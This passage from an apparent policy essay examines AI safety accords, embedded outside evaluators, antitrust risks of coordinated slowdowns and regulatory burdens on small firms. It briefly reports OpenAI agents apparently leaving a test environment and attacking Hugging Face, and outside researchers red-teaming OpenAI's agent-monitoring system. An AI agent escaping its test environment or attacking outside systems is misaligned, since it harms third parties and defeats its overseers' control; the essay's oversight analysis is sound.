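| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

Because the accord sets dates, it is easier to check than most principles in this field. Anyone will be able to see in January whether Meta has named an auditor. Judging whether the audit is any good will be much harder because, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the Gujarat experiment suggests she is right to ask.

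The promises about embedded evaluators are further along. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish.

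METR, an outside reviewer, published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The second review gave the public information about AI systems that do AI research, a subject that governments had left out of all six agreed texts. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this review raised concern among researchers about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI without people.

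OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them unreleased model versions, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on the assessment.

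But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work at OpenAI for only four months, and that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and may withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, though these terms come from Apollo's own announcement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for such assessments don't exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

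This is a performance gap, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have an ordinary employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which OpenAI cited in its announcement. A weak shared promise can therefore give a company an excuse for not keeping a stronger one. The accord may still have done some good by extending outside assessment to Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had not made Altman's promise.

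Limited access is also much better than none. In October, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and EU competition law bans agreements that limit production or technical development. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release new models less often could look like an agreement to keep prices high. Even one company's public statement that it will slow down if its rivals do could look like an invitation to form a cartel.

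A good purpose doesn't necessarily excuse such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the engineers could not replace competition with their own view of what public safety required.

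Governments can investigate companies even for agreeing to do more than the law requires. In 2019 the US Justice Department opened an investigation into Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It closed the case the following year without taking action, but the legal costs of such an investigation could discourage companies from making an agreement on AI.

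Most of what the White House accord asks for is legally safer than an agreement on the pace of AI development. Each company can hire an auditor or form a board committee by itself, and competitors can usually develop common tests or warn each other about dangerous behaviour in models. Competition law is mainly an obstacle to agreements on pace, which are also the commitments companies are least willing to act on alone.

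Governments can remove the obstacle that antitrust law poses. If a law limited every company's training runs, companies wouldn't need to agree on limits themselves. The US Defense Production Act also allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if officials supervise the agreement. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. A president who wanted to slow AI development could try the same route, though Trump has said he doesn't want a slower pace.

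### Incumbents and paperwork

Critics of common rules argue that they protect companies that are already ahead. A $5 million audit takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Privacy law offers some evidence for this. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, reports that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated.

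Members of the Frontier Model Forum did much better than other companies on the White House commitments. They may be more careful, but they also helped shape what counts as good practice, and the forum publishes technical guides to it.

Legislators can answer much of this objection by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computation. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that commitments fit a company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that develops no models to protect model weights. But an exempt small company might one day build a dangerous model cheaply, so a better threshold would depend on what a model can do as well as on its developer's revenue.

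The complaint that scores reward paperwork is stronger. If a score is based on published documents, a company can improve it by hiring people to write more of them, without making any model safer. OpenAI ranked first in the study of the White House commitments, but its agents broke into Hugging Face nineteen months after the period the study covered.

Documents are still useful because they give outsiders something to test. Bonta can accuse OpenAI of deception only because the company published promises about safety. Scores could also give more weight to results, such as how often outside testers get past a company's monitoring, or how quickly the company notices that its agents have left a test environment. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a regulator could ask every company to measure and shorten that delay.

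Scoring results would create another problem, since companies that look harder for incidents will find more of them. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. AI companies could get similar protection for incidents they report quickly and in full, but face larger penalties for those that somebody else discovers.
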